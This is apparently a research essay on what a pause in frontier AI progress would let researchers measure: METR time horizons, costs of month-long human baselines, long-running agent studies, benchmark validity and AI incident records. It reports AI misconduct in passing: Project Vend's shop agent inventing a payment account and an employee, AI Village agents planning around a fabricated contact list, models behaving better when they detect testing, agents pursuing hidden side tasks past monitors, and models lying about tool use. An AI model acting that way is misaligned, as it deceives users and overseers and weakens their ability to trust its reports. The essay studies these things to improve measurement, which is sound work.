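By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that the best models failed. Cotra counted 19 tasks that METR expected to take people more than 8 hours, none of them longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from the collection, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve to each draw. When a draw includes few of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, little in the data lowers the curve for long tasks. That is why the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, with an upper limit more than twice the length of the longest task.

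In March 2026, METR found that small changes to its analysis also moved the estimate a long way. In one test, it counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only raise its success rate. With a few odd failures on easy tasks removed, the curve fitted to the results dropped more steeply at the long end. In another test, METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the collection, and the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

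A month of work, about 160 hours, is far beyond this range. Suppose two models have a 12-hour horizon, but one has a slope of 0.6 and the other 1.2. The formula gives the first a 17% chance of completing a month-long task and the second a 4% chance. METR can estimate slopes from shorter tasks, but it can't tell from them whether the curve keeps its shape out to a month. Fifty month-long tasks would test this directly, since the first model should complete about nine of them and the second about two.

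METR tried to keep up by releasing Time Horizon 1.1, which had more long tasks, in January 2026. But its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. On 8 May, a little over three months after the release, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

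How long a collection lasts depends on the room left at the top. If its longest tasks take people *m* hours, the frontier horizon is *h*, and the horizon doubles every *T* months, then the frontier reaches the longest tasks after

*T* × log₂(*m*/*h*) months.

With *T* at 3.6 months, a frontier horizon of 40 hours would reach 160 hours, the length of the longest tasks, in just over seven months. If METR needed a year to write those tasks and time people on them, the horizon would pass 400 hours before the work was finished. If model progress stalled, the collection would stay useful.

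### The November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities they tested as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

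Part of the difficulty is that METR had to estimate most of the human times in the new collection. This was sensible because newer models would have come out before proper timings were finished, but it leaves the scale least certain for the long tasks that test the best models. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. Random errors of that size largely cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to guess too high or too low does not. METR acknowledged in January that such a bias in the long tasks could make it misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

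Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models did improve somewhat at evaluation design, with METR rating newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

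One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as it can in much of coding and mathematics. Nobody can check a choice of research direction that way, because it may take months to find out whether the direction was any good. The same delay slows evaluation. During a stall, researchers could ask a model to choose between several projects, then carry out all of them and score the choice when the results came in. At the current pace, developers would have replaced the model two or three times by then.

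A stall would not give METR a trend on these tasks, though, because it would supply more measurements of only one level of ability. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends in hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. To see a trend, METR would have to run older models on the new tasks, which isn't always possible. When METR (2026) moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

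### What the reanalyses found

The doubling time has held up better than the horizons. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis barely changed it. ErnestScribbler also tested what happens if the human times are all too long or all too short, and found that an error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor too, so the number of months between doublings stays the same.

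The reanalysis also counted attempts by people who tried a task and failed. METR leaves these out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But someone who gives up after twenty hours would have needed longer than that to finish, and counting such attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's March analysis suggested a correction in the opposite direction. The longest tasks in a noisy collection are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length, and correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. The two corrections might roughly cancel out, but no one can be confident of that without better human data on long tasks.

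ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the doubling time. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, those people's fast times would make the tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. The best models' horizons would then be too low compared with those of older models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

Fithian and Nguyen asked instead whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems could do it, then plotted that against human time. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range but hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes, which is why going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is comparatively easy. Their statistical models also predicted results on tasks not used in the fitting better than METR's usual approach did. They do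 not dispute the exponential growth, but recommend checking for such flat stretches whenever someone adds longer tasks.

Difficulty may level off again at longer task lengths. Cotra points out that it is nearly impossible to divide an hour of debugging among several people, while teams routinely divide a month-long project into parts. If agents can divide work in the same way, a model that reliably completes two-week tasks might be able to keep progressing on projects of almost any length. A modest improvement could then raise its measured horizon from weeks to years. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project well enough for workers who never see the whole might itself take two months. Testing agents on month-long tasks with measured human times would show whether difficulty still rises with length at that scale, which seems the best scientific reason to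 pay for such a set of tasks.

### What month-long human baselines would cost

Suppose METR wanted three people to complete each of fifty month-long tasks. At 160 hours per attempt, the work would take 24,000 hours and cost $2.4 million at $100 an hour, not far above the $1.9 million that the Active Site trial cost. The table shows how the cost changes with the design.

| Design | Hours of skilled work | Cost at $100 an hour |
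|---|---|---|
| Fifty tasks, three people each | 24,000 | $2.4 million |
| The same, if half the attempts fail and METR replaces them | 48,000 | $4.8 million |
| Ten tasks, three people each | 4,800 | $0.48 million |
| Fifty tasks, three teams of four each | 96,000 | $9.6 million |
| 300 tasks, three people each | 144,000 | $14.4 million |

More money can't shorten a task that takes a person a month. If 150 people started on the same day, they could finish the basic design in four weeks, but METR would have to find 150 suitable people who were free at once. Thirty people doing five tasks each would need five months, during which a frontier that doubled every 3.6 months would grow 2.6-fold. A pilot would add at least another month, and it would be hard to skip because a fault in the scoring program that wastes an afternoon on a short task could waste a month on these.

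The people would also have to work without AI for the scale to show unaided human time, and METR's productivity experiments suggest that many would refuse or drop out. Those who left would probably be the ones struggling most, so the remaining times would understate how long the tasks take. METR should at least record when and why each person stopped, so that analysts can use the failed attempts as ErnestScribbler did.

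Timing three successful attempts at each task would give a much more precise measure of its length than an expert's estimate. Based on METR's estimates of the noise, 80% of the time the geometric mean of the three timings would fall within a factor of 1.8 of the task's true length, and an expert's estimate would fall within a factor of nearly four. This assumes that month-long tasks are no noisier than the shorter ones METR studied.

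The ten-task version may yield the most information for the effort. METR would have experts estimate how long all fifty tasks take, then time people on ten of them to check whether the estimates were too high or too low on average. By the same noise figures, ten tasks would measure that shared bias to within about a factor of two, and all fifty would measure it to within about 1.4. A factor of two is rough, but it is only one doubling, or 3.6 months of progress at late 2026's pace. The ten-task version would also fit into a short stall, and it wouldn't need a stall if METR could recruit thirty people at once.

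No plausible budget would cover measuring which month-long tasks an agent can do almost every time. METR estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The last row of the table gives the cost of timing humans on the tasks in one such band. For many dangerous or safety-critical uses, the reliability that matters is closer to 99% than to 50%.

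The agents' side of the study would be quicker. Six runs on each of fifty tasks is 300 runs, which could be done in parallel with enough computing power, though that might not be available in a chip shortage.

### Watching agents for weeks

Even a perfectly calibrated time horizon would leave out much of what people want to know about long-running agents. An agent might take two days to complete a task that would take a person a month, and the test would then provide no evidence about how the agent behaves in its third week of running. Researchers have to run an agent for weeks to learn whether, over that time, it drifts from its goal, builds on its own mistakes or occasionally does something it shouldn't.

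AI Village, a public project that the group AI Digest started in April 2025, gives models from several companies a computer each and a shared chat, and sets them a common goal for days or weeks. The first team raised about $2,000 for charity in roughly a month. Agents later asked to organise an event wasted time on a contact list that one of them had made up, though a small crowd came. Errors often accumulate this way, when one agent states something false in the chat and all of them plan around it.

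Anthropic's Project Vend (2025) had one agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, manage a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The agent sold goods at a loss, let customers talk it into discounts, and told some of them to pay into an account that did not exist. At the end of March it described a conversation with an employee who was not real, then insisted it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. It returned to normal after deciding this had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not fully explain why the episode began or ended. In a later phase the shop mostly stopped losing money, but Anthropic had changed both the model and the tools, so the improvement can't be credited to either one.

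These projects are good at revealing kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, but poor at showing how often failures happen. One strange episode in one month is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every forty months to more than five a month. AI Village also adds new models as companies release them, so its record over a year covers a changing group of agents. A stall would let the organisers keep the same group for as long as they liked, provided they also froze the scaffold.

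Longer runs alone would not solve the problem of rare events. Suppose an agent has a one in a thousand chance of serious misconduct in a month of work. Researchers who watched a hundred month-long runs would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If they saw nothing, they could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 3%, because the upper limit after *n* clean runs is roughly 3/*n*. To show that the rate was below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 clean runs. Even that rate would mean many incidents for a model with millions of users.

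Watching one agent for 3,000 months, if anyone could, would be no substitute. An agent that writes a false note in its memory on Monday may act on it every day until Friday, so those days are not independent observations. Statisticians allow for this with a correction. If researchers watch *r* runs for *k* days each, and the correlation between days in the same run is *ρ*, the data are worth about

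*rk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent days. Ten runs of thirty days with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 19 independent days instead of 300.

But short runs miss any failure that becomes more likely with time. If an agent has a constant 1% chance each day of an error it can't recover from, it will get through 20 working days 82% of the time, and researchers could calculate that from many one-day runs. If its memory slowly fills with mistakes, the daily risk might be 0.5% in the first week and 3% in the fourth. Researchers would need long runs to see that increase, and many of them to get enough failures in each week to compare. A useful study would therefore start perhaps several hundred agents together, run them for a month or more, and plot the failure rate by week.

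Researchers would then have to find the failures. People can't read several hundred months of logs, so they would rely on another model to flag suspicious behaviour. When METR had agents pursue a second task alongside their assigned one, the chance of detection depended on how strong the monitoring model was compared with the agent. Researchers can estimate how much a monitor misses by planting examples of misconduct. If it catches 80% of the planted cases and flags eight real ones, the true number is probably closer to ten, as long as the real cases are no harder to spot than the planted ones.

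A bigger worry is that, as METR reports, AI systems typically know they are being tested and behave better as a result. A low rate of misconduct in a staged study is therefore only weak evidence of a low rate in ordinary use. METR is considering highly realistic simulations, but is not sure they are feasible. Records from real deployments are stronger evidence, but they involve real customers and real damage, and companies rarely share them.

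Most of this work doesn't need a stall. A well-prepared team could run several hundred agents in parallel for a month and publish before frontier capabilities had doubled. The cost of computing power and the lack of access to logs are greater obstacles than the pace of progress. A stall becomes necessary when the runs have to last six months or a year. Those runs can't be sped up, because they depend on suppliers who take a week to deliver and customers who reply on their own schedule.

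### Collaboration and changing surroundings

With both kinds of study finished, researchers would know how a model's success changes between a day's work and a month's, and how often it fails badly over a long run. A high score on month-long tasks might still not mean that the agent could do a month of someone's job. All of METR's tasks were self-contained when it reviewed its method's limitations in January 2026, while most projects that take people months involve other people. METR gives the example of an AI with a three-year time horizon, which might be able to replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or might be able to do the whole project alone. METR's method could not distinguish these two cases because none of its tasks involved a continuing exchange with a person.

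The gap already looks large for much shorter tasks. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal figures with horizons on METR's scale. At an 80% success rate, he put the internal horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. On METR's scale, the horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

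The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and instead converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An 80% horizon also depends heavily on the slope of the curve, as the earlier example of 12 hours and 1.2 hours shows. But gaps of this size are not unusual. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks.

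Task designers could add some of the missing features to a month-long test. They might script a client who changes the requirements on day ten, or update software the project depends on, and give people and agents the same surprises at the same points. A script keeps the comparison fair but can't respond to an unexpected question the way a colleague would. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring the calendar time a team needs instead of one person's hours, which would at least be a more sensible scale for work that teams can divide. This would be expensive, as the $9.6 million row of the budget shows, and it would measure how difficult a project is for a human team, not how well an agent would fit into one. To measure that, researchers would have to put agents on real teams and wait to see how the projects turned out.

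## Could a stall show whether benchmark scores predict real harm?

Researchers can put agents on real teams to see whether high scores lead to useful work, but they can't stage real harm. They have to wait until people misuse AI or AI fails them, then work out which model was involved and how much it contributed. A stall would give them time to do this, but would also leave them with the same few models to compare.

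### From a score to damage

A high score means danger only if several other things are also true. Suppose a model does well on a virology test. The test has to measure knowledge of virology rather than skill at multiple-choice questions, and that knowledge has to help a person or an agent do something they could not do before. Someone then has to try it, and both the model's safeguards and outside defences, such as the police or a hospital's infection control, have to fail before any damage is done.

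| Link in the chain | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| The test measures the capability | Audits of benchmarks |
| The capability helps a person or agent | Uplift studies, cyber ranges, long agent tasks |
| Someone tries to cause harm | Misuse reports, criminal investigations |
| Safeguards and defences fail | Trials with and without safeguards, exercises with live defenders |
| Damage follows | Incident databases, fraud and health statistics |

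Strong evidence for one step between a benchmark score and real harm doesn't make up for weak evidence for another. Agents now solve AISI's hardest cyber range, but that result doesn't show how many people will use them in attacks. The Active Site trial found a gap at an earlier step, since chatbots that beat virologists on written questions gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for measuring what a person and a model can accomplish together, partly because fixed tests miss harms that develop over a long exchange.

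The amount of real harm depends on the number of requests as well as the failure rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes weighting a model's failure rate in each category by how often that category comes up in real use. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of test questions about medicines and 1% of those about explosives. If users ask a million questions about medicines and a hundred about explosives, the model will give about 10,000 harmful answers on medicines and one on explosives. Developers can estimate how often each topic comes up in ordinary conversations. For catastrophic misuse, they don't know how many people would try, and a single harmful answer could do more damage than all 10,000 about medicines.

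### Do safety benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. This section is about predictive validity, which is how well a test's scores predict real-world outcomes such as harm. A test can have one without the other. A perfect test of virology knowledge might not predict attacks, because few would-be attackers have a laboratory. A test that claims to measure bias but measures reasoning instead might still predict user complaints, if models that reason badly cause more of them.

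In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the largest recent check of construct validity, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as refusal or bias, and dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. They then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in a similar order.

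Capability benchmarks usually agreed with each other, even when they were meant to measure different things, such as knowledge and reasoning, but safety benchmarks often did not. Many correlations between safety benchmarks in the same group (refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content) were close to zero or negative. In one analysis, whether two benchmarks shared a scoring format predicted their agreement about twice as strongly as whether they were meant to measure the same concept.

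The bias benchmark BBQ shows how this can happen. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias benchmark for which companies report results when they release a new commercial model.

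Tests may disagree because they measure different behaviours, such as refusing a direct request for a weapon and refusing a disguised one. Both behaviours may matter, so low agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad. But someone who wants to predict harm then has to choose which behaviour to base the prediction on.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found the same problem inside a single benchmark. HarmBench is a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. They took published results for 81 AI models on 398 of these requests and tested whether one overall tendency to refuse could explain them. They fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the rest. The best statistical model with a single score per AI model had a prediction error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for one with separate scores for direct requests,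 requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text.

Copyright accounted for much of the difference, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mainly on whether the model memorised it. When Stewart and colleagues left copyright out, separating direct from embedded requests still helped slightly (0.278 against 0.293). They could not run the same audit on three similar datasets, because models already passed 92% to 94% of the items. AI judges scored all the responses, so some of the pattern may come from the judges.

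Both audits concern harmful behaviour, but neither compares scores with anything that happened outside a test. They are still worth doing before a stall. If researchers used the overall HarmBench score to predict fraud and the prediction failed, they would not know whether refusals are irrelevant to fraud or whether the copyright items had obscured a real relationship. The audits also need little computing. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end chips, which is less than a week on a server with eight of them.

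### What have scores predicted so far?

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested predictive validity directly, but for usefulness rather than harm. They ran 23 open-weight models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and on eight tasks that should need common sense, such as working out what a character in a story wrongly believes. To see whether the benchmarks helped, they predicted each family's task results from those of the other five, with and without the commonsense scores.

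The scores clearly improved predictions for two of the eight tasks, tracking false beliefs and judging whether a series of physical events is plausible. They helped less on a third task, and the results for the other five were mixed or showed no improvement. A model's rank on a task differed from its rank on a benchmark by an average of six places. Once Gevers and Daelemans accounted for model size, family and scores on unrelated tests, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task was statistically significant, although a sample of 23 models gave them little power to detect one. Cleaned-up versions of the benchmarks predicted no better than the originals.

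The tasks in that study were short written tests, so real outcomes could differ even more from the scores. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. Most concern usefulness, but some involve harm. One hospital system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases despite good results in internal testing. Because the collection includes only failures, it can't show how often a good score is misleading. A proper check needs complete records of outcomes. Hospitals can keep these for sepsis because they learn which patients develop it whether or not the software gives a warning, but few organisations keep such complete records of harm from chatbots.

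OpenAI has come closest to testing this, using its own users' conversations. In *Deployment Simulation*, researchers gave a new model the openings of past conversations and counted how often it misbehaved in its next reply. Before the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, they registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. They did so before they could see any real usage data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

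Realistic tests predicted changes in behaviour after release better than difficult ones did. *Predicting LLM safety before release* reports on behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. The simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts, which is close to chance. Challenging prompts are useful for finding failures, but a model's failure rate on them seems to be a poor guide to how often users will encounter those failures.

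Outsiders can get some of the same information from public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. They generated new replies from five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with the rates in real use. The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.65, and the predictions were wrong by a factor of 3.6 on average. For the six behaviours most connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. The shared conversations are mostly short chats, so they contain little of the long, tool-using work in which agents fail.

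This is evidence of predictive validity for ordinary conversations, but OpenAI predicted bad output rather than the harm it might cause. A fabricated fact may lead someone to make a dangerous decision, or the person may notice the error and disregard it. Both studies also come from one company, which used its own models to judge the replies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.) describes an "evaluation gap" between models' test results before release and their behaviour afterwards. It cites an experiment in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the link from test results to real harm as unsolved. It adds that researchers have no agreed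 way to combine benchmark results, uplift studies, usage data and incident reports into one estimate of risk. No public study seems to compare benchmark scores across many models with recorded harm.

### Why more time doesn't mean more evidence

A study of whether benchmark scores predict real harm would plot each model's score against the rate of harm from its use and measure the correlation. Each model would supply only one point, however many users it has. A stall would let researchers measure each model's rate of harm more precisely, but it would also stop new frontier models from adding points to the plot.

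The number of models limits what anyone can conclude. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty in a correlation *r* by converting it to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. Suppose researchers find a correlation of 0.7 across ten models. Then *z* is 0.867 and its standard error is 0.378, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.127 to 1.608. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from 0.13 to 0.92. The score could be almost useless or an excellent guide.

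| Number of models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 40 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as independent. Models from one company share training data, safeguards and often customers, so ten models from three companies provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Desai and colleagues therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole families of models.

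A long stall could make it harder to tell whether benchmark scores predict real harm, because the models in common use would have more similar scores as cheaper and open-weight models caught up with the frontier. If the true correlation is 0.7 and the spread of scores halves, the standard correction for a narrower range gives a correlation of about 0.44. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval around that would run from −0.26 to 0.84, so researchers could not tell whether the score predicted anything. They would learn more by including older and weaker models that people still use than by comparing only the best ones.

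Safeguards can also obscure the link between scores and harm. Several companies released models with extra protections in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If companies guard their most capable models best, higher scores may go with less harm. Suppose one model scores 40 and its safeguards stop half of all misuse, while another scores 80 and its safeguards stop 95%. If the harm that gets through is proportional to the score, the stronger model causes a fifth as much (4 units instead of 20). Someone who looked only at scores and harm would conclude that capability makes models safer. But the test would have worked, because it showed the company which model needed stronger safeguards.

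### What a quiet year could establish

For catastrophes, there may be no outcomes to plot at all. Researchers would be left with the same upper limit as for agents that run without incident, about 3/*n* after *n* independent opportunities for harm. This is the rule of three. The exact limit is the probability *p* at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance,

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

and it is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

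If each year counts as a single opportunity, *n* is 1 and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the annual probability of catastrophe. Five years without a catastrophe would lower the limit to 45%. Getting it below 1% would take 299 such years, with conditions unchanged throughout.

Counting attempts instead of years helps less than it might seem to. If 1,000 people made serious attempts during a quiet year, the rule would put an upper limit of 0.3% on the chance of catastrophe per attempt. But at that rate, 1,000 attempts a year would produce three catastrophes on average. With 10,000 attempts, the limit per attempt would be ten times lower, and the expected number would still be three. Also, nobody knows how many people try, and attempts that rely on the same model and the same trick for evading its safeguards are not independent.

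Most people already have other reasons to think the annual risk is well below 95%, so the question is how much a quiet year should change their estimate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) answers this question for safety tests by comparing how likely a clean result is under two possible failure rates. With 520 test prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the two possible rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

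The same reasoning applies to catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks the annual chance of AI-assisted mass murder is either 1% or 2% and considers both equally likely. A year without such an attack would be 99% likely if the first figure is right and 98% likely if the second is, so it should lower their confidence in the 2% figure from 50% to 49.7%. Preparing an attack could also take longer than a year, so an attack that someone began preparing during the stall might not happen until after the stall ended.

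Kaur suggests looking for evidence that distinguishes the possibilities more sharply. Suppose a team of skilled testers could get dangerous help from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team tested a model and got no such help, that would be as strong evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure would be that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why uplift trials and expert testing are better uses of a stall than waiting for a catastrophe.

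Common harms are easier to compare between models. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's million users loses money to a scam in which the model played a part. That is 1,000 cases, and chance alone would move the count by only about 6% either way. A second model with the same number of users and 1,200 cases would be clearly worse. Fraud, bad medical advice and emotional dependence on chatbots could all be common enough to compare this way, though getting good records of them is a bigger problem than chance.

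### What the records contain

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm and near-harm from AI. It held 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so either harm is very rare or the database records only a tiny fraction of it.

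*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains how incidents get lost. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record, and pass it to someone who reports it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and meet its criteria. If half of the remaining incidents pass each of these six steps, fewer than 2% enter the database. If 80% pass each step, 26% do. Two equally common harms could therefore differ almost 17-fold in the records.

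Dramatic events with an obvious link to AI and an English-speaking victim are the most likely to enter the database. Governments may keep terrorism-related incidents secret, so the database is weakest on some of the harms that matter most here. It also misses gradual harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone would report. A benchmark that predicted dependence perfectly might therefore look useless when compared with these records.

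Raw incident counts also depend on how large and well known a company is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Researchers can infer little from this about the safety of OpenAI's models unless they know how many people used them and how closely journalists were watching. The study links incidents to the company that provided or deployed a system. To test a benchmark, researchers would also need to know the exact model version and its safeguards, which a news report may not mention.

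Developers' own misuse reports can be more specific, because companies can see the conversations and accounts involved. But they mostly describe misuse the company caught. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the number of cases can rise because a company spends more on detection or changes its criteria. A company that looks harder will therefore seem to have a more dangerous model. The reports also miss people who run open-weight models on their own machines, and can include attempts the company stopped before anyone was hurt.

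Some of these faults have partial remedies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes a method that divides the number of incidents by estimated use, adjusts for reporting delays, and uses search trends to separate real increases from bursts of publicity. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses, events that could have caused harm, as incidents. Including them would give researchers many more cases, and aviation already has a confidential system for reporting them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tests how well language models classify incident reports, but better classification helps less because it can't recover incidents that nobody reported.

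*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a calculation that shows how much bias it would take to overturn a result. If one group of models has *R* times the recorded harm of another, a hidden factor could explain the whole difference only if it were associated with both the grouping and the recorded harm by a factor of at least

*R* + √[*R*(*R* − 1)].

For a twofold difference, this is about 3.4. Differences in reporting could easily be that large, as the 17-fold example shows, so a twofold difference in an incident database is weak evidence. A twofold difference in a survey that asked every user the same questions would be much more convincing.

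### A study that could work in a stall

The best study would compare models in use at the same time, so that most changes in users, scams and defences affect all of them. A stall would help by keeping the same models in wide use long enough for slow harms to appear.

Before collecting any outcomes, the researchers would register a prediction for each model, such as the number of users per 100,000 who will lose money after following its financial advice. They would state which benchmark scores they used, how they converted them into a rate, and how long they would follow users. They would also register simpler predictions for comparison, for example that every model will have the same rate, or that harm will depend only on general capability. The benchmark is worth using only if its predictions are more accurate than these. There are dozens of safety benchmarks and only a few models, so some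 benchmark will match the outcomes by luck, and the researchers need to choose theirs before they see the results.

The researchers would have to deal with several other explanations for any difference they found.

| Other explanation | How it could mislead | What researchers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | A popular model causes more harm in total | Compare rates per user or per conversation |
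| Type of user | Vulnerable people or criminals may prefer one model | Assign volunteers to models by chance |
| Safeguards | Strong filters hide a dangerous capability | Record filters and include models with similar scores but different filters |
| Reporting | A famous company attracts more complaints | Ask all users the same questions |

Wellbeing may be the best place to start, because researchers can ask people about it directly. One candidate benchmark is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which scored ten leading models on 809 measures, such as whether a model encourages a student to think independently. The models avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the evaluations that tested for it. But simulated users held the conversations and another AI model scored them, so the results don't show whether any real person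 was better or worse off.

A trial could randomly assign volunteers to one of these ten models for six months and measure their loneliness, sleep and dependence on the chatbot before and after. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two models, which researchers usually call a small effect, the trial would need about 390 people per model, or 3,900 in all, which is large but not unusual. It could show convincingly that one model is worse for people than another. But it would provide only ten data points, one per model, for estimating how well ImpactBench scores predict such differences in general, so the estimate would still have the wide interval in the table above. Repeating the trial with another 3,900 people would barely narrow that interval.

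The researchers could learn somewhat more from the same models by predicting several outcomes at once. Sheahan and Carroll had only five models, too few to learn much about any one kind of behaviour. But they ranked the models separately for 18 kinds, and the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.57, which was very unlikely to be chance. A wellbeing trial could likewise test whether benchmark scores for dependence, bad health advice and flattery each predict the matching outcome. The results from those five or ten models might not hold for models built differently.

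Fraud would be harder to study, because a victim rarely knows which model wrote the message. Companies would have to give independent auditors access to their logs, and banks or the police would have to help match cases to accounts. Researchers could still test safeguards if a company introduced a new fraud filter country by country, in random order. They could then check whether reported losses fell where the filter was active. If criminals moved to another company's model, losses would stay the same even though the filter worked on the model it protected, so the study would have to track fraud across all the major models.

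Researchers who predict serious harm can't ethically keep the prediction to themselves for a year. Once a company knows, it will probably strengthen its safeguards, and the prediction may then fail because the company acted on it. Researchers could register two predictions for each model, one for its current safeguards and one for stronger ones, and agree beforehand on how much harm would end the comparison early.

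## Which studies would fit a stall of a few months, a year or longer?

Researchers who track real harms may have to end a comparison early to protect people. Any study run during a stall could also lose its value if a better model comes out before the study is finished. Whether researchers finish in time depends largely on how much they prepared before the stall began.

### How long each kind of study takes

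The Active Site wet-lab trial has the best-documented preparation. The trial occupied four people for over a year, and Righetti's post for METR seems to count the eight weeks in the laboratory as part of that time. If the work ended with the last laboratory session, at least ten months of it came before the first session.

The RAND cyber trial ran for three to five months, and Aguirre and colleagues published it four to five months later. Desk-based studies of experts can be much shorter, like Anthropic's three-day protocol-writing trial with biologists.

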